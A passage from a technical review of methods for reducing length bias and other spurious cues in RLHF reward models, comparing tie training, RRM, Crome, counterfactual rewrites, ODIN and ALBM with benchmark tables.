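On artificial data that satisfy the theory's assumptions, the weights on spurious features shrank about as much as predicted. Moya and colleagues then added ties to the training data of the small neural networks that had been only 25% accurate when the spurious correlation reversed. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on reversed pairs rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs. Ties made little visible difference in small training sets, where random error was the larger problem.

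In the test closest to practice, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. They tested the model with that correlation intact, with it removed, and with it reversed.

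| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With 30% non-informative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

An informative tie pairs two hotels of nearly equal quality. One, chosen at random, gets the best irrelevant details, and the other gets the worst. In a non-informative tie, the slightly better hotel gets the better irrelevant details.

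Adding ties makes the training set larger, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. The post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* gives two reasons to doubt this. Adding more ordinary pairs hadn't helped the neural networks, and with the same amount of data, training on informative ties scored 10 points higher in the reversed test than training on non-informative ones. The second reason is stronger because it comes from the same language model and task.

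The model trained on informative ties did worst when the correlation was absent. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well in all three tests, so either this one still used them in some way or the test sets differed in difficulty.

A modest number of ties produced much of the gain. Averaged over five runs, accuracy in the reversed test was 64.1% without ties, about 11 points higher when 10% of the training pairs were ties, and 86.4% when half were.

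Some ties also teach the model far more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that the update from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(d/2)$, where $d$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses, so a tie that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. A few ties increase the model's overall reliance on spurious features, and the theory predicted which ones would do so in the artificial data.

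One remedy that uses fewer ties is to train a model without ties first, then choose the ties whose two responses it scores most differently. With 500 ties chosen this way from a pool of 2,000, accuracy on a new set of hotel pairs with reversed correlations was 92.1%, against 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, where the safer response in each training pair usually contained more emojis, accuracy with that correlation reversed was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. Correcting the bias in the emoji task also lowered accuracy on pairs that kept the original correlation, from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties.

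RRM's filter applies almost the same rule to ties, since a probability error of 0.2 corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. The filter is therefore sensible if the ties are genuine.

### Is an off-topic pair a true tie?

The theory of tie training requires the two responses to have the same quality. The researchers could arrange this for hotels, but Liu and colleagues tie whatever two responses the shuffling brings together. When Moya and colleagues presented their method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they suggested such pairs for cases where nobody knows what the spurious cue is. They are more cautious in *Selective Tie Learning*, released that October, where they note that responses to different prompts generally differ in substance, so their theory doesn't cover these ties, and that they have not tested them.

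Whether the tie label is right depends on what counts as quality. If quality means only how well a response serves the prompt, an off-topic pair is close to a true tie. For example, two egg recipes are equally useless to someone who asks for the capital of Australia. But coherence, correct arithmetic and harmlessness are virtues whatever the prompt, and labeling these pairs as ties trains the reward model to give less weight to such virtues.

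In the formula above, the weight on quality also shrinks if the tied responses differ in quality. In the simplest case, where quality and length are uncorrelated and the tied responses differ equally in both, the two weights shrink by the same proportion, so the scores become smaller but the trade-off between quality and length stays the same. Moya and colleagues found that imperfect ties still worked in artificial data, but there the average squared difference was 50 times larger in the spurious features than in the relevant ones. Random off-topic pairs aren't guaranteed to differ so much more in spurious features.

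Safety is the clearest problem, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For the capital question, their rules count an egg recipe and instructions for building a weapon as a tie. Preferring a prompt's own response to one borrowed from another prompt can also produce bad labels. Suppose two prompts both ask for dangerous instructions, and each has a refusal as its chosen response and a harmful answer as its rejected one. If the shuffling pairs their responses, the harmful answer to the first prompt is labeled better than the refusal borrowed from the second, although that refusal would suit either prompt.

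Such cases may be rare in a large mixture of datasets, and RRM's safety scores on RewardBench rose or stayed level. Liu and colleagues suggest removing these cases with a separate safety model or with AI feedback based on written rules.

The ties might also have contributed to the loss on reasoning. Under an unrelated prompt, a correct proof and one containing "7 × 8 = 54" are labeled a tie, even though the mistake is visible without reading the problem. When discussing the smaller model, Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that reasoning and safety are partly independent of the prompt. A RewardBench score for the version without ties would have helped test this.

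On-topic ties avoid most of these problems, but someone has to find or write them. One source is the pairs that annotators rated equal and dataset makers discarded, such as those missing from HelpSteer2-Preference. If these pairs are labeled at random, nobody has to decide which of two nearly equal responses is better, as the tie-training post points out. Spurious cues can sway that kind of decision. Crome, a later method built mainly on rewritten responses, also uses tie labels.

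The judge's bias can still affect which pairs count as ties. Suppose a judge scores responses by quality plus $b$ times length. If two responses get the same score, their true quality differs by $-b$ times their difference in length, so the longer one is slightly worse. A model that learns to score such pairs equally must give length $b$ times the weight of quality, so with enough of these ties it would acquire the judge's length bias.

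## Do rewritten responses separate quality from length?

Present evidence suggests that rewritten responses only partly separate quality from length. Training on them can reduce how often a reward model favours longer answers, and it can improve a model's judgement of quality, but no study has clearly shown both in the same model. The main difficulty is that a rewrite meant to change one thing usually changes several.

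Rewriting a response can produce a pair of on-topic responses that differ in only one respect. RRM recombines existing responses, and the pairs it constructs never compare two on-topic responses, so a reward model trained on them can still favor the longer of two such responses. For example, a 120-word method for boiling an egg could be rewritten in 40 words with the same steps, which changes only the length, or in 120 words with the wrong cooking time, which changes only the quality. Such pairs are called counterfactual pairs because they show what the response would have been if one attribute had been different.

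### What to rewrite, and which response wins

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used rewrites to work out which of two existing responses had the better content, rather than simply labelling two versions with the same content a tie. From 699,000 preference pairs, they kept those in which the longer response had won and the two responses fell into different length bins. There were five bins, the shortest ending at 41 tokens and the longest starting at 377. They sampled 50,000 of these pairs and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of rewrite, about 470,000 of each.

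A content-fixed rewrite keeps the meaning of a response but matches the length of the other response in the pair. To match the length, GPT-4o-mini added or removed filler, repeated or cut sentences, paraphrased, or changed the format. A length-fixed rewrite stays in the same length bin but changes the content, for instance by dropping details or swapping facts. In one example about a singer's career, "fourth studio album" became "fifth".

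The original response is labeled the winner over its length-fixed rewrites. Labels for content-fixed rewrites depend on the scores of a reference reward model. Suppose the model scores a long response A above a short response B. The researchers replace A with A′, a version about as short as B, and score the pair again. If B now scores higher, the comparison has flipped. They classify a pair as length-biased when more than half of its rewritten comparisons flip, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). The flipped comparisons then become training pairs with B labeled the winner over A′, although the original dataset labeled A the winner over B. The final training set has about 199,000 flipped pairs and 214,000 length-fixed ones.

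The flip is good evidence that the reward model's preference depended on length or on something else that changed in the rewrite. It is much weaker evidence that B is better than A′, because the label comes from the same reward model whose first preference the researchers had just rejected.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) edits the quality of responses instead, so nobody needs to list the spurious cues. In its method, Crome, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) first names the attributes that make an answer to the prompt good, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Gemini then improves rejected responses and worsens chosen ones, one attribute at a time. Each edited response is paired with its original, and the better of the two is labelled as preferred.

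These pairs can easily bring length back in. A more complete answer is usually longer, so the improved versions will tend to win with more words. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also place pairs of responses, both original and edited, under an unrelated prompt and label them as ties. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\ell_{\mathrm{tie}}(\Delta),$$

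where the first sum covers the original pairs as well as the edited ones, $\ell_{\mathrm{tie}}$ is the same tie loss as for RRM, and $\lambda$, the weight on the ties, is 1 in the experiments. From about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Gemini generated roughly ten times as many attribute edits, and the researchers added about as many ties as there were original pairs. They then applied RRM's filter with the same threshold. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

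A third design keeps the chosen response unchanged and adds a known bias to the rejected one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o added one feature to the rejected response, and the preference label stayed the same. They needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature because they fine-tuned existing reward models instead of training new ones. Since the feature is always added to the rejected response, this design risks teaching a model to penalise it everywhere.

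*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) builds pairs in the same way but first searches for the biases automatically. A small language model, the explainer, reads two responses and proposes reasons why a reward model scored one higher, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Another model tests each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the higher-scoring one's falls. After the explainer was trained with DPO to prefer reasons that had passed, 38% to 48% of its proposals passed, depending on the models involved.

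The method identified six suspect habits from 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B: padding, prestigious language, restating the user's own context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o then wrote these habits into rejected responses.

### Less preference for length, but little better judgement

To find out whether a reward model's taste for a feature is excessive, one has to know how much people like it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 prompts per feature and prepared two responses to each, an ordinary one $R_i$ and a version $R'_i$ with more of the feature. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores $R'_i$ higher and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the majority of three human judges prefers $R'_i$. The two measures are

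$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i |m_i-h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of a feature, such as length, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The model's skew should match people's skew on the same pairs, which need not be 50%. But the two can match even when the model and people disagree on individual pairs. If people prefer the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it only in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

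The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. Averaged over the five features, miscalibration was 39.4%.

All four reward models had been trained on Skywork's preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 pairs from that dataset for the source of these preferences. When only one response was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The size of the imbalance was a poor predictor of miscalibration. Structure had the largest reported imbalance but the lowest miscalibration, about 13%, because people also liked the structured versions. Jargon was close to balanced, yet the models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs.

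Fine-tuning on the constructed pairs lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also cut the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. The results for individual features, in percentage points, are much less even.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
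|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Jargon and vagueness account for the whole improvement in miscalibration. The changes for the other three features roughly cancel out, and none is distinguishable from zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases in miscalibration for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the original models' preference for structure was no stronger than people's and their preference for sycophancy was weaker.

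The length result is the interesting one here. Skew fell from 60% to about 45%, well towards the human figure, but agreement with people hardly improved. If fine-tuning only ever moved verdicts from the longer version to the shorter one, then for every 100 pairs about 9 verdicts became right and 6 became wrong. The models learned to like length less, without learning much about when extra length is worth having. (Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, as the human judges' agreement rate on the length pairs was only 72%.)

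Kim and colleagues provide a more extreme case. They fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter model that was already trained on preference data, and tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena in which the winning response was at least two length bins shorter than the loser. They also trained a second model from the same base language model without the earlier preference training. For a third, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

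| Reward model | Shorter response is better | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| Original, fully fine-tuned | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
| Original, fine-tuned with LoRA | 24.8% | 49.7% | 28.8% |
| New model on constructed pairs | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.8% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests and 25% on the third, where each prompt has four candidate answers. Full fine-tuning therefore removed the preference for longer responses but gave the model almost no measurable preference to replace it. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't compromise general performance, but a model that averages 48.6% had little performance to lose. It did well on only one subset of RewardBench, chat, where full fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 71.8% to 49.1%.

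The way the pairs are built may explain this. Despite their name, content-fixed pairs compare A′ with B, a response of about the same length, and never compare a response with its own shorter version. The length-fixed pairs also match in length, so neither half of the dataset trains the model on how to treat a difference in length. Nothing in these pairs would teach a new model a length preference, which fits the 50.8%. An existing preference doesn't increase the loss on these pairs, so it should survive unless training overwrites it incidentally. That would explain why it survived LoRA but not full fine-tuning.

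Kim and colleagues didn't train a model on either half alone. That ablation would be valuable because both halves remove length as a cue, but the labels on the length-fixed half are easier to defend than those on the flipped half.

Kim and colleagues' policies did better than these accuracy figures would suggest. They trained the policies with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval. The two policies trained on the new reward models had length-controlled win rates of 36% and 37%, against 19% for the policy trained on the original, and their answers were little more than half as long. Raw win rates rose less, from 28% to between 31% and 33%, and the policy before reinforcement learning had varied from 22% to 32% across three runs. The safest reading is therefore that the answers became much shorter while their quality stayed about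 the same. The ranking held when they repeated the evaluation with two stronger Llama models, although all the win rates were much lower.

It is still odd that a reward model with near-chance accuracy is useful for training. It may have learned to detect the omissions and factual errors in the length-fixed rewrites, which RewardBench may not test well. Or perhaps it was enough that the model stopped rewarding padding.

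### Better judgement, but no separate test of length

Crome shows the opposite pattern. Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback, each in a pairwise form and a Bradley-Terry form, which scores each response separately. The table shows their average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model | Form | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
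| Gemma-2-9B | Separate scores | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.18% | 82.04% | 83.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separate scores | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.75% | 66.23% | 70.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Separate scores | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% |

Crome leads in every row. The 9-billion-parameter figures average three training runs with very similar results, so the 5.3-point lead in the first row isn't due to chance. Most of that lead comes from safety, where accuracy rose from 74.70% to 87.14%, and reasoning, where it rose from 87.27% to 94.39%. In these areas, it is hardest to justify RRM's practice of labeling two off-topic responses as a tie. Crome also trains on such ties, but it adds pairs that contrast a sound answer with a damaged version of it, both shown with the prompt they are meant to answer.

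On Chat Hard, Crome scored only about a point higher than RRM when the model compared answers in pairs, and 3.3 points lower when it scored each answer separately. This is probably because RRM's training data includes winning answers paired with the wrong prompts, which teaches a model more directly to spot off-target answers.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, a set of RewardBench examples altered by paraphrasing, typing errors, irrelevant code and similar changes. In the pairwise form, Crome scored 72.71% and RRM 64.68%. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome scored 74.02%, slightly below RRM (75.20%) and the ordinary model (74.55%). This lower score would be consistent with Crome having dropped some cues that predict UltraFeedback's labels but not quality. Neither benchmark isolates length, so these results can't show how much of the length bias went away.

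Some of the improvement probably comes from Gemini's knowledge passing into the reward model. When Srivastava and colleagues used a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, to name the attributes and write the edits, Crome's RewardBench average fell to 85.15% and its lead over RRM roughly halved, to 2.6 points. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than copy its rewriter. That seems fair, but the drop also suggests that a good part of the original lead depended on a strong rewriter.

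The comparison of tie labels is more informative than the one in RRM. Srivastava and colleagues trained one version with attribute edits alone and four with different ties added:

- two responses under an irrelevant prompt
- a response and its paraphrase
- a chosen response and a rejected one rewritten to match its content but keep its own style
- an equal mixture of irrelevant-prompt ties and matched rewrites

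All four beat the version without ties. Irrelevant prompts gave the best average on RewardBench, and the matched rewrites gave the best on reWordBench.

Removing the ties made no detectable difference in RRM, perhaps because its mismatched winners already discourage the model from rewarding length. Crome has no such pairs, and its attribute edits may even strengthen the link between length and winning, leaving more length bias for the ties to correct. It also makes sense that the matched rewrites worked, because they are ties between on-topic responses, where a length bonus is most harmful.

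Crome's advantage also held in best-of-N selection. For each of 2,985 prompts, Crome and RRM each picked an answer from candidates generated by the same policy, and GPT-4 compared the two picks. With 4 candidates, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better 28% of the time and RRM's 14% of the time. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

More training on ordinary pairs might have produced the same gains as constructed pairs. Of the four groups, only He and colleagues test this directly. They fine-tuned three reward models on either their targeted pairs or an equal number of general preference pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to biases, and JudgeBench tests general ability. Each cell gives the scores of the original model, the model trained on general pairs, and the model trained on targeted pairs, in that order.

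| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, general pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Anyone comparing only with the original model would have credited all of it to the debiasing. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where general pairs accounted for a third of the gain for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral. For the Skywork model, which was already more resistant, the targeted pairs added less than half a point over general ones on either bias benchmark. Padding is only one of the planted habits, so these scores don't isolate the effect of length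 either.

### What else changes in a rewrite

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with a sentence that names three benefits of exercise: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, so it is also more technical and more informative. A reward model that prefers it may be responding to the length, the jargon or the extra facts, and someone planning an exercise routine might reasonably prefer it too.

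Similar errors can make a label wrong. One of Kim and colleagues' length-fixed edits is elaboration, which in their example about the singer adds the names of two hit songs, yet the rule still labels the original as better. A label can also be right for a reason other than the intended one. To illustrate precise uncertainty, He and colleagues add "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, though nothing in the prompt supports that figure. This makes the answer worse in substance, so a model can rank it lower without becoming less susceptible to well-founded uncertainty, or to unfounded uncertainty that sounds good.

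The rewriter's style can also become a cue. In the planted pairs, a language model rewrote every loser and no winner, so a reward model could lower its loss by learning to score GPT-4o's phrasing lower. This is plausible because *One Bias After Another* found reward models sensitive to the styles of particular language models. Crome is less exposed because its rewrites include both winners, which improve a response, and losers, which damage one.

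Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem in their test pairs with a method called RATE. GPT-4o rewrites a response to be longer, then rewrites the longer version to be shorter, and the test compares the two rewrites. Because both are in GPT-4o's style, the effect of that style roughly cancels out. For the training pairs, they used a single rewrite and describe no separate check of whether it changed anything else.

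Kim and colleagues filter their rewrites with a classifier that predicts whether two responses have the same content. But they trained it on the rewrites themselves, labelling every content-fixed rewrite as having the same content and every length-fixed one as having different content. The classifier therefore learned to recognise which instruction GPT-4o-mini had received, so a rewrite that failed to follow its instruction in a common way would still pass. The filter removed well under 1% of the content-fixed rewrites and about 1% of the length-fixed ones.

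Srivastava and colleagues describe running automated quality checks, such as fluency scores, before applying RRM's filter. The filter is meant to select informative pairs, but it can also raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 constructed labels are wrong, and the ordinary reward model judges 80% of all pairs correctly. If the filter keeps the pairs where the model disagrees with the label, it keeps 180 of the 900 correct labels and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 31%. The actual error rate may be far lower, and Crome's results suggest that the mistakes weren't ruinous, but a filter of this kind needs a separate check on the labels.

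He et al. have the most thorough checks of the four. They discard a planted pair unless the intended habit is present and the chosen response is still better in substance. For the rewrites that test the explainer's reasons, they first have a language model quote the passage that shows the feature, then ask for an edit around that passage. They compared these guided edits with a plain instruction on 50 response pairs, using GPT-5-mini to grade from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite changed the feature and preserved everything else. The guided edits averaged 9.60 for adding a feature and 9.32 for removing one, against 9.38 and 7.97 for the plain instruction. Removing a feature seems harder than adding one, which matters for methods that shorten responses. GPT-5-mini had also written the rewrites, but a second grader, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the guided edits similar scores. All of these checks rely on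 language models, which may miss the same subtle changes as the rewriter.

### Edits that cover only some qualities

Even perfect rewrites can mislead a model if they vary too few of the features that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines this problem in text classification, where people had tried to remove spurious cues by making small edits that reverse an example's correct label. The results had been mixed, though in theory the method should work well.

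They explain why with a linear model. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, some features that are truly related to the label, and a spurious cue that also correlates with it in the training data. For example, three quality features might each have mean $0.58y$ and the spurious cue mean $y$, all with independent noise of variance 1. The cue is then as informative as the three quality features combined. Least-squares regression on the original data gives each quality feature a weight of 0.19 and the cue a weight of 0.33.

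If we add an edited copy of every example, changing all three quality features to the values typical of the opposite label but leaving the cue unchanged, each value of the cue occurs equally often with both labels. The cue's weight then drops to zero, and each quality feature gets a weight of 0.29. This is the ideal outcome, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the cue.

But if the editors change only the first quality feature, the other two stay the same when the label reverses, so the regression gives them a weight of zero, as it does the cue. The first feature gets a weight of 0.43. On new data where the cue is no longer informative, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the model trained without any edits. Joshi and He prove more generally that incomplete edits can be worse than none when the edited features carry a small enough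 part of the signal.

They found the same effect in a real task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. An editor can reverse the answer by changing "eating" to "drinking", or "two children" to "three children", and a model trained only on the first kind of edit may stop using numbers. Models trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on new examples of the same kind. On edits involving negation they scored 55.0%, while models trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 69.3%. In a question-answering task, however, training on simple word replacements beat the unedited baseline on every kind of edit tested. The human edits also introduced new cues and strengthened an existing link between negation words and one of the labels.

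The argument applies only partly to reward models. In Joshi and He's example, edits drive the weights of unedited features to zero. In a linear reward model trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, pairing a response with its edited version has no effect on those weights, because the loss depends on the difference between the two responses and unedited features are the same in both.

Those features can still lose influence. Suppose a reward model gives accuracy and tact a weight of 1 each, and training on many accuracy edits raises accuracy's weight to 3. An answer that is one unit more accurate now beats one that is two units more tactful, though it would have lost before. Real reward models also aren't linear, and training on one quality can disturb what the network has learned about another.

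Srivastava and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for an idealised version of Crome. The error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of quality attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones, so having many unknown cues adds little error. The proof assumes that each edit changes a randomly chosen quality attribute, so enough edits will cover them all. It also assumes that editing quality leaves the spurious features unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that this second assumption often fails in practice, which is partly why they added the ties under irrelevant prompts.

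The first assumption depends on how well a language model can list what makes an answer good, and the list may include surface features. For a request for a table on global warming, Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Conciseness is sensible for that request, but including it means that some edits train the reward model to prefer a particular length. If it were left out, no edits would directly train the model to treat padding as a fault. Joshi and He's remedy is to use more kinds of edit. With the size of the training set held fixed, their models did better on a different dataset as the number of kinds increased.

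## When does removing the length cue lower accuracy?

Removing the length cue lowers accuracy most when the longer response is preferred in most test pairs and the reward model has learned little besides length. On other test sets, the same corrections leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. A drop in accuracy may mean that the model has stopped copying the labellers' bias or that it has stopped rewarding useful detail. Researchers disagree about which explanation is right, and the usual test sets can't distinguish between them.

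### Is a preference for longer answers an error?

Most work on length bias treats any correlation between score and length as a fault. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 in an ordinary reward model and called it undesirable, since the model's training pairs had no explicit preference for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues give this view some support. They measured how strongly having more of a feature correlated with being preferred, and found an average correlation, across length and four other surface features, of +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

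Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right weight for length depends on the prompt. They expect people to want a full answer to an open-ended request for an explanation, but a direct answer to a question about what makes garlic spicy. On this view, a reward model that ignores length is also wrong, because it misses a real preference.

Responses can also get longer when nobody has asked for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who scored responses with written checklists instead of a model trained on preferences. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, which carried 90.2% of the weight, but not more of those that require something to be absent. A checklist made mostly of things to include will therefore favour longer answers, even if every item on it is reasonable.

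Human judgments don't clearly separate length bias from a preference for quality either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated pairs of outputs of known relative quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Annotators preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, and a wider gap in length did not make them detectably more likely to do so. Annotators then judged the pairs again with the lengths reversed, but the paper warns that this still doesn't isolate length bias, partly because regenerating a text to a new length may change its quality.

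### Balancing and ODIN on WebGPT

The best-known evidence that debiasing can lower accuracy comes from Bu and colleagues. They trained four reward models on the WebGPT pairs, starting from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first was an ordinary reward model, the second used the length balancing that Singhal and colleagues had tried in 2023, and the third followed *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which has separate outputs for quality and length. The fourth used ALBM, Bu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts how much length counts according to the prompt.

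The last column of the table is the unweighted average of the two before it, which is what the accuracy would be if longer and shorter responses won equally often.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, longer response won | Accuracy, shorter response won | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
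| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Balancing and ODIN removed most of the correlation with length but lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 4.3 points, respectively. On pairs where the longer response had won, the error rate rose from 19% to 44% with balancing and 45% with ODIN.

Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and take the errors as a sign that debiasing fails people who want detail. But they sorted the pairs only by which response won, without looking at the prompt, so a pair in which a careless labeller chose a padded answer to the garlic question also counts as length-sensitive. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a result about length-sensitive prompts, which is more than the experiment can support.

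A model that merely stops using length as a tie-breaker would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of test pairs. In half of all pairs, the model can judge quality and is right 80% of the time, whichever response is longer. In the other half it can't, so it picks the longer response. It will be right in 90% of the pairs that the longer response won and 40% of the pairs that the shorter one won, or 70% overall. If it instead guesses at random when it can't judge quality, it will be right 65% of the time, both when the longer response won and when the shorter one did.

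In the example, accuracy falls by 25 points in one group, rises by 25 in the other and drops by 5 overall. On WebGPT, balancing lowered accuracy by 25 points in the first group and raised it by 27 in the second. The example's result is the same whether longer responses win because they contain more, because length correlates with a quality the model can't detect, or because the labellers were lazy.

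More generally, if the longer response wins a share $p$ of the test pairs, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{long}}+(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{short}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the changes in the two groups. The ordinary model's figures imply that $p$ was about 59% in this test. With an even split, balancing would have raised accuracy by about 1 point, and ODIN would have lowered it by only 0.3. Nearly all of the measured loss therefore consists of points that length used to earn. Whether it deserved them is the original dispute again, and would require fresh judgements of the pairs that the longer response won.

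The loss of accuracy also varies a great deal between datasets. On StackExchange questions, balancing and ODIN each lowered accuracy by more than 6 points. On rm-static, a subset of Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, they lowered it by 0.1 and 0.3 points. However, a good part of the length cue remained, since the correlation fell only from 0.66 to 0.32 and 0.23. Results can also differ for the same procedure on the same dataset, since balancing had lowered accuracy on WebGPT by about 9 points for Singhal and colleagues.

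### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation) adds two extra outputs to the reward model. Its score is

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+p(x)\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $q$ is a quality score, $\ell$ is a length score and $p(x)$ is a weight that depends on the prompt alone. (This $p$ has nothing to do with the share of pairs above.) Training discourages $q$ from correlating with length and encourages $\ell$ to do so. Nobody has to mark which prompts need long answers, because the model learns the weight from the ordinary preference labels. If longer responses usually win on a certain kind of prompt, the weight for such prompts goes up.

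On WebGPT, ALBM had the highest accuracy of the four models, and its lead over the ordinary model would be larger on an evenly split test. Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two other datasets and with two other base models. ALBM beat balancing and ODIN in all four cases, by about 2 to 5 points. It beat the ordinary model only on rm-static, and was 0.3 to 1.7 points behind in the other three cases. ALBM therefore seems to reduce length bias with less loss of accuracy than balancing or ODIN, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy over the ordinary model.

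To check whether the weight was sensible, Bu and colleagues took human-rated answers from four topics, including baking and legal advice. They lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. In all four topics, the ordinary model relied heavily on length and ODIN relied on it little. ALBM's reliance followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely.

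That is encouraging, but four topics are not many, and the human correlation is itself in dispute. ALBM can learn how much labellers favour length on each kind of prompt, but it can't learn how much length should count, so if labellers reward padding in answers about baking, ALBM will learn to reward it there. Its overall correlation of −0.02 is not reassuring on this point, because the model was still 16 points more accurate when the longer response had won.

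### Corrections built into training

Data construction is meant to make length uninformative. The alternative is to keep the preference pairs unchanged and modify the model or its training loss, which usually requires specifying the cue.

ODIN was an early example. It splits the score into $q+\ell$, trains the sum with the Bradley-Terry loss, and adds the term

$$|\rho(q,\text{len})|-\rho(\ell,\text{len}),$$

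where $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The added term pushes everything that rises with length into $\ell$, which the developers drop before training a policy. They need to name the cue and measure it in every response. A batch contains many prompts, so this is a pooled correlation, with the faults of such measures. The term also penalises the quality score for rising with length when the longer responses in the batch really are better.

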